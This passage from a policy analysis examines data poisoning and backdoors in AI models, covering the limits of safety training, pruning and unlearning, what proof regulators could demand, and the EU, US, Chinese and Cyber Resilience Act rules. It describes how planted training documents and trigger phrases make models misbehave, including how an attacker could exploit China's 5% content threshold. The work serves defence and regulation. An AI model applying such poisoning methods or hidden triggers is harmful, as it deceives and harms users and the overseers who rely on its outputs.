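### Two pieces of official advice

NSA also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. It recommends this only when there are few poisoned examples and the developer adds the clean data during training, since the measure can't repair a finished model.

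For backdoors, the evidence goes against this advice even when both conditions hold. Souly and colleagues planted only 250 documents, yet more clean data did not weaken their effect, probably because it didn't contain the trigger. NSA suggests creating the additional data from small variations of existing examples, which could make things worse, because a developer who hasn't found the poisoned examples may copy them too.

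NSA gives this advice in a passage about inaccurate information, not backdoors. The advice is more plausible there because clean text can contradict a false claim, and it also fits the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured. It is reasonable for some kinds of poisoning, but anyone who relied on it against backdoors, the hardest kind to notice, would be falsely reassured.

NSA also gives only a tentative rule for telling drift from an attack. Gradual changes in performance are "more likely" to indicate drift, and abrupt ones an attack. In high-stakes uses such as healthcare, NSA recommends examining the input data directly.

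The rule fits systems that learn continuously from their users, as the chatbot Tay did. But a bank's model is often fixed between updates, so a sudden fall in accuracy during that time must come from something other than a change in its weights, such as drift. When the bank installs a new version, all the changes take effect at once, whether they come from poison, honest mistakes or improvements, so their suddenness is almost no evidence of intent.

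A backdoor may cause neither kind of change. Monitoring accuracy can reveal drift and crude attacks, but consistently good performance is not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### What further training can and cannot remove

Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor that developers have failed to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors deliberately planted in models. Training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour even made the backdoors harder to detect, so a model that behaves better after such training may only have become better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar inputs.

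Removing poison from a trained model is much easier for someone who knows what the attacker planted and can train the model to do the opposite, as Souly and colleagues did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a specialised form of training helped without knowledge of the trigger, but this was shown only in the models tested.

Another approach is to delete the part of the model responsible for the poisoned behavior. Hughes and colleagues tried this by pruning some of the model's components. Removing half of one type of component cut the success rate of the attack on refusals from about 21% to 7%, but the model kept only about three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. Pruning worked less well against attacks that made the model write negatively. After the researchers removed 90% of the components, the model did no better than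 guessing on the knowledge test, yet the attack worked more often than before.

Finding the part of a model that controls the poisoned behaviour is also difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger, and found internal features that identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. But disabling a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily stop the behaviour, because other features may control it. Disabling some of those other features could suppress the language switch, although the researchers already knew the triggers.

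A falling attack rate can also mislead. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents to produce a set phrase whenever they recognised the trigger, and scored this separately from the harmful action. An agent that still produces the phrase but no longer takes the action has kept part of its backdoor, which tests that count only harmful actions would miss. Further training might then restore the harmful action.

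Unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget selected examples, has the limitations that King and Saade report. Both unlearning and retraining from scratch require someone to identify the poisoned examples first. If a regulator ordered a developer to retrain and the poison was still in the data, the new model would probably learn the same backdoor.

### What proof a regulator could demand

A regulator could not reasonably demand proof that a large language model has no backdoor, because nobody can currently provide it. For a small model that only sorts cases into categories, such as the bank's lending model, a regulator could demand a partition guarantee, which comes close to such proof by giving the number of poisoned records each decision would withstand.

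For language models, the most a regulator could ask for is a documented search with measured error rates. To test a filter, an independent examiner could add harmless marked documents to a copy of the data and count how many the filter caught. If it caught all 300 of 300 added documents, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the filter misses less than about 1% of that type. The examiner should write the documents, because a developer would be tempted to write ones that its filter could catch. They should include plain statements as well as gibberish.

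The same applies to scanners. A supplier that claims a false-alarm rate below 1% should have tested about 300 clean models without a false alarm, not 13. It should also report separate detection rates for fixed phrases, subjects and other kinds of trigger, using backdoors that somebody else planted. Testing at one stage would not be enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another.

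Proving that a model has a backdoor is more feasible than proving that it has none. A scanner alarm should lead to further investigation, not a penalty. A reconstructed trigger would be much stronger evidence if it repeatedly changed the model's behaviour on new prompts but had no such effect on a comparable clean model. Even this would not show who planted the trigger or why. Some developers plant triggers in their own models as fingerprints, so that they can recognise copies.

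## Legal duties in the European Union, the United States and China

Nobody can prove that a large language model has no backdoor, so a law against data poisoning has to hold developers to a lower standard than proof. The EU AI Act requires appropriate measures and mentions data poisoning by name. The United States has no general duty to protect training data, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale and has drafted guidance on data poisoning. China sets numerical limits on forbidden content, but a dataset with a planted backdoor could easily stay within them.

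### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cyber-security of high-risk AI systems, meaning those in certain sensitive uses or regulated products. Paragraph 5, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, requires these systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. They must also include, "where appropriate", measures against:

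- attacks that try to manipulate the training data (data poisoning)
- attacks that try to manipulate pre-trained components (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make a model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these problems. A bank that only filtered its incoming data would cover prevention and some detection, but it would also need a plan for handling any poisoned data it found.

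These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops or commissions a system and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is a provider if it fine-tunes a model to score its own applicants. If it buys a finished scoring system, it is normally only a deployer, and its main duty is to follow the provider's instructions. Article 15 places no duty on the broker that sold the repayment histories or on Common Crawl. The base model's developer has duties elsewhere in the Act, but Article 15 applies to it only if it also provides a high-risk system.

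Article 25 requires the bank and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The article does not mention datasets, so a data broker could argue that it has no such duty.

The list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank must therefore protect its lending model from data poisoning, but has no such duty for a fraud detector trained on the same customers' data. The list also omits the coding assistant used by the bank's engineers, although an attacker who manipulated it into recommending insecure code could do just as much damage.

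The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may not cover insiders. Read narrowly, it excludes a clerk who falsifies loan records, because the clerk works for the bank, and a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples, because the contractor has permission to write them. But the later words on data poisoning are not limited to particular kinds of attacker, and a regulator could reasonably rely on them. This broader reading makes more sense, because insiders and contractors are among the people best placed to poison data.

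### What "where appropriate" leaves open

The words "where appropriate" leave unclear which attacks a provider must address and how much effort it must make. The law firm Lewis Silkin finds "some element of proportionality" in the obligation. The Commission's summary of the article omits "where appropriate" and mentions only measures to prevent attacks, but it is not legally binding.

For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including credit scoring, the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance. A bank that provides its own credit-scoring model can therefore start using it without outside approval of its choices, although an authority could still disagree with them later.

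One possible test comes from safety regulation, which often requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic paper, draws on this idea and offers criteria for matching controls such as data governance and cybersecurity to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. Under such a test, checking the hashes of the broker's files would almost always be appropriate, because it costs very little. Requiring the bank to train 200 separate models and combine their outputs by vote would be harder to justify, because this raises costs and can lower accuracy.

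The main difficulty is estimating the risk, because there are no reliable figures on how often people poison loan records. A bank could use that uncertainty to justify doing a great deal or almost nothing.

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later inputs. This duty would apply if the bank's model learned from its own past refusals. It fits less well when outsiders deliberately feed a system bad material, as Twitter users did with Tay, so paragraph 5 would have to cover those cases.

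### The quality duty in Article 10

Article 10 of the EU AI Act regulates the quality of training data. Providers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data that take account of its origin. They must also check the data for gaps and biases. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

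The requirements in Article 10 of the EU AI Act don't depend on intent. If a broker marks defaults as repayments, the records contain errors whether the broker lied or mistyped. If the broker leaves out the defaulters who worked for one company, the data is no longer representative. Article 10 therefore covers data that a dishonest clerk has altered, whether or not the clerk counts as a third party.

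The EU AI Act's requirement that training data be as free of errors as possible is less useful against a careful attacker. If 50 of the 100,000 loan histories in a bank's data set are false, the set is still 99.95% accurate, and the bank could plausibly say that this is as free of errors as it could manage. Clean-label poisoning might not involve any errors at all. Article 15(5) is better suited to these cases because it requires the provider to consider attacks as well as error rates.

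Neither article clearly makes the bank responsible for the text that trained its base model. Article 10 covers the datasets used to develop the high-risk system, and the bank could argue that these are its own loan records. A stricter reading would be hard to apply, because the bank often cannot see the pretraining data. But the base model is a pre-trained component, so Article 15(5) applies to it. Scanning the model for triggers and testing it again after fine-tuning would be natural ways to comply.

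A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, says that providers may use outside firms to certify their data governance, including the integrity of datasets. That could help a small company without its own specialists. But such a certificate would be only as reliable as the checks behind it, and the certificates that NSA recommends have the same weakness.

### General-purpose models

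Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber-attack. The article does not cover smaller general-purpose models, including many that a bank might fine-tune.

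Article 55 doesn't mention data poisoning. Its security duty would cover an intruder who altered stored training files. Whether it would cover a misleading web page is less clear, because a crawler can collect the page without anyone breaking in. The duty to assess systemic risks might apply if poisoning could cause large-scale harm, for example by making a widely used agent run an attacker's programs.

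The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Most of its security measures concern the theft of unreleased weights, but its measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. This is the closest the code comes to a direct rule on poisoning, and it specifies no method or detection rate.

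The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. It makes less sense for poisoning, because a weaker model may still have many users, and a poisoned copy could harm them all. Warner raised a similar objection to the White House commitments in 2023.

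A separate duty, which covers more developers, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must include where the training data came from, how the provider filtered it, and what the provider did to detect unsuitable sources. Providers that release a model openly are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The AI Office could learn from these documents that a provider had never checked its data for poisoning, which a public summary probably would not show.

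### When the EU duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. The amending law of 2026, known as the Omnibus, instead sets fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

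This delays the bank's duty by 16 months. Many systems already in use on the starting date will be exempt for longer, because the Act generally applies to them only once their design changes significantly. A bank that installed a poisoned lending model in November 2027 might therefore have no duty under Article 15(5) to look for the poisoning until it redesigned the system.

The main duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The developer of a large base model will therefore have security duties under the Act for a while before a bank that builds on the model does.

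### The European draft standard

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act does not specify which tests to run or what results are good enough. The Act leaves such details mainly to harmonised standards. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is *Artificial intelligence* (2026), better known as prEN 18282, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote at the Commission's request. Its clause on data poisoning has separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks, and the clause on model poisoning follows the same pattern. Other clauses cover testing resistance to poisoning, the criteria for passing, and the documents a provider must keep.

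The draft standard's stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. How much the standard adds to the Act will depend on those criteria. Requiring providers to measure how many planted examples their filters catch would give customers and regulators some evidence of how well the filters work, but a provider that only has to describe its process could comply with a filter that catches very little.

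The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's draft lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another, as long as it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also says that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. Both positions are realistic, given how poorly current methods detect some backdoors. But they could also let providers substitute a well-written justification for a good test result.

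The Act's definition of a data poisoning attack refers to the training data, while the draft's also includes data that a finished model uses or retrieves. Under the draft's definition, a Pravda article that a chatbot finds through search could be data poisoning even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It makes sense to protect both training data and retrieved data, but the remedies differ. An operator can block a page from search in minutes, whereas a model that learned from the page may need retraining.

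A provider would need other standards, because the draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves out ordinary protections for servers and networks. It also does not replace the rules on data governance, which cover much of Article 10.

CEN-CENELEC opened the draft to comments from its national members in May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft's page at DIN, the national standards body. A June listing showed the draft as not yet published or harmonised and gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

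The first edition of prEN 18282 may keep faults that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards. A draft that does well at the comment stage can skip the usual formal vote, and its drafters then deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a reviewer who objects to a weak poisoning test may have to wait until the second edition for a fix. Even if the standard is published on time, providers of listed systems will have less than 11 months to apply it before their duties begin.

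### ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code

EN 304 223, a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, already contains a more specific rule on training data. ETSI based the standard on the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025. Both set out 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal.

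The UK code recognises that developers who train on public data will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore tells them to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and when they collected it. A developer who learns that someone altered a page in a particular week can then check whether the altered version is in its data.

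This requirement suits the way poisoned pages reach a model, because it covers only facts that a crawler can record automatically and does not depend on the developer recognising poison in advance. It would not stop the attack, however, and a developer that had discarded the text might know that it had used the page but not what the page said. The UK code also requires developers to publish hashes for any model components they share, which would reveal changes made to a base model after release but not a backdoor already in it.

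Following EN 304 223 does not give the bank a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. Following it could still help the bank show that its measures were appropriate, at least until prEN 18282 is ready.

### Overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

Software vendors in the EU also have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements. It requires products to protect the data they store or process from unauthorised changes. Under one of its recitals, a manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning where the product is a high-risk AI system. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk systems.

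Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to spare companies from proving the same thing twice. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The company must therefore address data poisoning as well as ordinary software security, such as strong passwords and regular updates.

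The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap only in part. A vendor that sells lending software to banks may have to comply with both. A bank that builds a model only for its own use does not put a product on the market, so only the AI Act applies. Medical devices have their own EU safety rules and fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

### The United States without a general duty

American law has no equivalent of Article 15(5). A US bank may have to protect customer data and manage the risks of its models, but no general federal law requires it to check whether somebody poisoned its training data.

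California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, partly addresses poisoning. The largest developers must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. This protection helps against model poisoning inside the company, but not against a planted web page that changes the weights through ordinary, authorised training. The law also leaves out smaller developers, and a company can satisfy much of it by describing what it already does.

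Rules for particular industries go further. Medical devices are the clearest example, because manufacturers often need the FDA's permission before selling them.

### A medical device before the FDA

Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags possible tumours on chest scans. It trained the software's model on 50,000 scans from eight hospitals. A technician at one hospital had added a faint mark to 200 scans that showed tumours and labelled those scans healthy. They make up only 0.4% of the data, but the model misses tumours whenever the mark is present.

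The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what the company should submit. It lists seven kinds of AI risk that a cyber-attack could create or worsen: data poisoning, model inversion or theft, model evasion (inputs designed to fool a model), data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. It includes backdoors under bias, as something an attacker might plant during training to trigger biased behaviour later. The tumour case fits that description only loosely, because the backdoor would harm anyone who had a marked scan.

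FDA warns in its entry on drift that an attacker could shift a device's input data slightly over time to make the device perform worse. This is better than NSA's rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack, because a manufacturer who followed FDA's advice would investigate a slow decline instead of assuming it was not an attack.

The company should explain how its security tests address the model's risks. The tests should include at least penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed input to see if it fails. Neither is likely to reveal the technician's backdoor, because the technician did not need to break in to label the scans, and a marked scan is valid input.

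FDA's other suggestions are more relevant. It suggests that a manufacturer might counter poisoning by validating, authenticating and cleaning its data, looking for anomalies, and using integrity checks such as hashes. A second radiologist who reread the 200 scans would probably notice that the labels were wrong. Software that looked for unusual features might find the mark. A hash would not help, because nobody altered the files after the hospital supplied them.

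To counter poisoning, the draft also suggests adversarial training, which usually means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. In the study that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, this kind of training made backdoors harder to detect. The draft mentions that adversarial training can reduce accuracy, but only in its advice on model evasion. It also suggests differential privacy for attacks that use forged data to cause overfitting or bias, but the formal guarantee would normally be very weak against as many as 200 scans.

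The performance study might expose the backdoor by luck. The FDA wants results for relevant subgroups, including different clinical sites and makes of equipment. If the test set contained enough marked scans from the technician's hospital, the model would do visibly worse there. If the technician had marked only training scans, the model would pass. In its draft, the FDA also asks how the company kept its test data independent of its training data. Keeping them independent is good practice for measuring accuracy, but it makes the mark less likely to appear in the test data.

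### What is binding on a US manufacturer

None of these recommendations is compulsory. FDA uses "should" for what it recommends but does not require, and it allows manufacturers to use another approach that satisfies the law.

The guidance was also still a draft in early October 2026. FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but has now made it a top priority for the following 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The final version will describe the agency's current thinking, but manufacturers will still be free to choose another approach.

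The binding rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to "cyber devices", which are roughly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber-attack. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, provide updates and patches, supply an inventory of the software components, and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

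Section 524B does not mention training data. A software inventory would list the programs used in the tumour detector but would not have to list the eight hospitals. The FDA could still argue that a device with a poisoned model is not reasonably secure. According to the draft, its cyber-security advice is meant to help manufacturers meet their duties under this section, which gives the advice some indirect force. A reviewer could ask a company that ignored poisoning how it had reached reasonable assurance without looking at the training data.

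The FDA's scrutiny also depends on how a device reaches the market. Manufacturers commonly use the 510(k) route, in which they show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For these devices, the FDA generally does not check whether the manufacturer complies with the rules on quality systems, and usually does not require a plan for monitoring performance after sale. For devices that need full premarket approval, it can require such a plan as a condition of approval. Monitoring could reveal, for example, that radiologists kept finding tumours the software had missed, though perhaps only after patients had been harmed.

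Generative AI makes the review harder. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that many of these devices rely on other companies' models, with limited information about the models' training data. The FDA's discussion paper, which does not commit the agency to any approach, explores assessing a device somewhat like a clinician. The device would first take tests of knowledge and safety, and the manufacturer would then show that it works under clinical conditions.

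Testing a device with questions, much as clinicians are examined, is a reasonable way to judge one that can answer almost any question, but it would be a poor way to find a backdoor. The questions, like those in other performance tests, would probably not contain the trigger. The comparison with clinicians fails for poisoning because a doctor who passes an examination is unlikely to have a hidden instruction to give the wrong answer after a certain phrase. The FDA would still need to ask where the base model came from and what its developer had done to protect it.

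### China's numerical tests

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data and base models from lawful sources and to improve the accuracy of their training data. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cyber-security standards committee published in February 2024, sets the numerical tests. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. These companies can assess their own compliance or hire a third party to do it, and regulators review the results when registering a service.

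TC260-003 tests a source before and after the provider collects data from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, the provider must not use that source for training. It then tests the combined training data in two ways:

| Check | Minimum sample | Share that must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Manual inspection | 4,000 items | 96% |
| Keywords and automatic classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% |

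In the smallest permitted manual sample, 160 items could fail and the dataset would still pass. TC260-003 still requires providers to filter known bad material out of their training data. The percentages test whether a source is acceptable and whether the filters have worked.

A successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and reportedly keeps the 5% limit and the sample of 4,000. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is not compulsory in itself, but a company that wants to register a public chatbot has good reason to follow it.

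These tests mainly screen for content that the state forbids or considers harmful. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, in groups that include threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. A smaller group covers inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with special safety needs, such as medical information. An inspector using that group might reject a false medical claim, but would have no reason to reject a harmless-looking sentence that linked a trigger to a command.

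The thresholds are also much too loose to stop a backdoor. In a dataset of 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, the manual inspection would almost certainly miss all 250, for the reasons given in the discussion of sampling. The automatic check would cover at least 26 million documents, about 25 of them poisoned, but the sample would fail only if it contained more than 520,000 bad documents. Even if a classifier recognised every poisoned document in the sample, there would be far too few to fail the dataset, although the provider would presumably remove the ones it found.

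The 5% limit could help an attacker keep good data out of a model. Suppose a useful forum has 10,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules. An attacker could bring it to the limit by adding about 420 more rule-breaking posts, and a provider that followed the standard would soon have to drop the whole forum. Careful providers might notice the sudden increase, but the rule treats a good forum under attack the same as a bad one.

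Other parts of TC260-003 are more useful against covert manipulation. Providers must be able to trace their data, such as through collection records for material they gather themselves and contracts for data they buy. They must not use purchased data if the seller cannot vouch for its source, quality and safety. People who label data must be trained, and nobody may both label and review the same material within a task. A colleague might therefore catch bad examples planted by a contractor, but only if those examples were in the sample the colleague checked.

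Chinese officials know that poisoning is a separate problem. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same committee issued in September 2024, warns that attackers may tamper with training data or insert errors into it. The committee has not turned that warning into a numerical test, probably because inspectors can count forbidden posts but have no agreed way to count unknown backdoors.

### An open duty, a review and a threshold

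The three approaches deal very differently with the same cases.

| | EU Article 15(5) | FDA review | Chinese tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges first | Usually the provider, for listed uses | FDA, before sale | The provider or an assessor it hires |
| A source with 6% forbidden content | No fixed answer | No fixed answer | Provider must reject it |
| 250 planted documents with a trigger | Suitable measures needed | Depends on the evidence a reviewer requests | Passes the percentage tests |
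| A base model with a backdoor | Named in the law | Mentioned in non-binding advice | Content tests on the data would miss it |
| A new kind of attack | Largely covered already | FDA can ask about it | May need a new test |

A duty that does not specify particular measures is the easiest to apply to new attacks. Legislators did not have to amend Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act when researchers found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. But a provider cannot know in advance how much protection is enough, and its own assessment may be the only one made. A cautious bank might spend heavily on checks that its competitors decide are inappropriate, and gain nothing unless a regulator or customer looks closely.

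Review before sale lets an outsider find problems while the company can still fix them. A reviewer can follow up a weak answer, for instance by asking the maker of the tumour detector whether anyone reread the hospitals' labels. This takes time and expertise, and it works best when the manufacturer has the data, because a reviewer can learn little about pretraining text that the manufacturer has never seen. Extending this kind of review to every bank, school and employer that uses a high-risk system would also be difficult.

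A numerical threshold is the most predictable type of rule for companies and the easiest to enforce, because two inspectors who use the same definitions should get similar results. China's threshold works reasonably well for its main purpose, since the share of forbidden material helps a regulator judge a source, but the same kind of threshold would not work for backdoors.

A European standard could combine some of these advantages by requiring providers who rely on Article 15(5) to reach a minimum score when an outside examiner tests their filters with marked documents. The standard would need regular revision because attackers can read it and providers would soon learn to catch the examples it used.

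## Reporting, liability and remedies after poisoning

A provider can follow every standard and still discover a backdoor in a model that customers are already using. If nobody has been harmed, the EU AI Act's incident rules probably don't require the provider to report it, although the Cyber Resilience Act may. The rules on compensation and crime are also poorly suited to this situation, because they were mostly written for cases with an injured person or an intruder.

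Suppose a software company sells a lending model that 20 banks run on their own computers. The company trained the model on 30,000 loan applicants' letters that it bought from a broker. An engineer later finds that the model approves anyone whose letter contains a certain phrase, and traces this to 300 of the purchased letters. The banks search their files and find that no applicant has used the phrase. Nobody knows whether the broker wrote the 300 letters or somebody else inserted them.

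### Whether the company must report the backdoor

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

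- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The unused backdoor has led to none of the listed harms. The European Commission's draft guidance, released for comment with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), doesn't change this. Under the draft, misclassifications and unexpected behaviour may count as incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. The backdoor might qualify as a malfunction, but the company would still need to find one of the listed harms.

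Even if an applicant had used the phrase, the company might not have to report the incident, because it isn't clear that the bank's bad loan would be serious harm to property. A backdoor that made the model reject applicants from one ethnic group would much more clearly need to be reported, because discrimination breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights.

When Article 73 applies, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the report at the latest 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, ten days if somebody has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Tracing a backdoor to its source could take longer, but the provider may send an incomplete report first.

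Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a lending model as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is hard to see how the reporting duty in Article 73 could cover such a model before then.

Article 55 would apply if the broker's letters had gone into a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The developer would then have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Because Article 55 uses the same term, "serious incident", it probably has the same gap. The definition of that term also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 regulates models. Under the Commission's voluntary code of practice, developers should report serious cyber-security breaches of a model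 within five days, but a developer might deny that buying bad data was a breach.

Article 20 fits the case better because it doesn't require harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the provider knows the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate and inform the authorities. Deployers have a similar duty under the Act, so a bank with reason to suspect such a danger must tell the company and the authorities, and stop using the model.

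The lending company could still argue that it owes no report. The Act requires appropriate measures against poisoning but does not require them to succeed, and a phrase that gets loans approved mainly endangers the banks' money. A maker of tumour-detection software could not make the second argument, since a backdoor that hides tumours is plainly a danger to health even before anyone uses it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* confirms that these duties, like the others for high-risk systems, do not yet apply.

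### The Cyber Resilience Act's wider trigger

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. They cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of products with digital elements sold in the EU, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). The lending software is probably such a product because the banks install it. A model offered only through an online service may fall outside the Act.

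The law firm Freshfields explains that a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Nobody has used the phrase, so the vulnerability doesn't meet this definition. But an incident is severe if it "affects, or could affect" a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running on a user's system.

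The word "could" may make even an unused backdoor reportable. Deciding who gets a loan is surely an important function of lending software, and the trigger phrase lets an applicant override that decision. The company might argue that training on bad letters is a quality problem, not a security incident, but reporting would be safer. The case for reporting would be even stronger if a coding agent had a backdoor that made it download and run an attacker's program.

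| Duty | What triggers it | Does the unused backdoor count? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | No | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Probably not | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Breach of the rules, or danger to health, safety or rights | Depends on what the backdoor does | Immediately |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerability | Evidence of malicious use | No | 24 hours |
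| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | Actual or possible damage to security | Arguably | 24 hours |

Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both periods start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer's complaint or a media report can start them. The Act does not require manufacturers to search their old products. A company that never looks for backdoors may have nothing to report, so the reporting duty by itself gives companies little reason to scan for them.

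Reports also create a risk. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that a register of serious unfixed flaws would be an extraordinary target for attackers. A backdoor is particularly sensitive because anyone who learned the trigger phrase could use it without technical skill until the company had replaced the model at all 20 banks. The company should probably leave the phrase out of its early warning.

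### An American proposal that would have counted near-misses

In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill with a much earlier trigger. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) defines an AI security incident to include any event that increases a third party's ability to manipulate a system and undermine its integrity. Planting the 300 letters would meet this definition even if nobody used the phrase. The bill also names data poisoning as a way to exploit an AI security vulnerability.

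The bill would have required NIST, the US standards agency, to set up a public database of AI incidents within a year of enactment. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could have reported confirmed or suspected incidents, and NIST would have decided which were important enough to include. It would have prioritized incidents that involved critical infrastructure, severe effects or widely used systems, and kept those affected anonymous unless they agreed to be named.

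The bill would also have required two existing catalogues of software flaws to cover AI vulnerabilities as far as practicable. This could have helped fill a gap in the G7's inventories for AI, which have no entry for known problems with datasets. If the broker's dataset had carried a public identifier and a warning, other buyers could have looked it up. The bill would have required the agencies to develop separate procedures for AI flaws that might not suit these catalogues.

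Another provision called for best practices on supply-chain risks, including poorly documented training data, large open datasets, and the use of remote or foreign workers to label data and provide human feedback. *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Warner and Tillis, 2024) justifies recording near-misses by comparison with aviation, where incident reporting has strengthened the culture of safety. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the AI database would have been voluntary and a company that found a backdoor before its customers did would have had a commercial reason not to report it.

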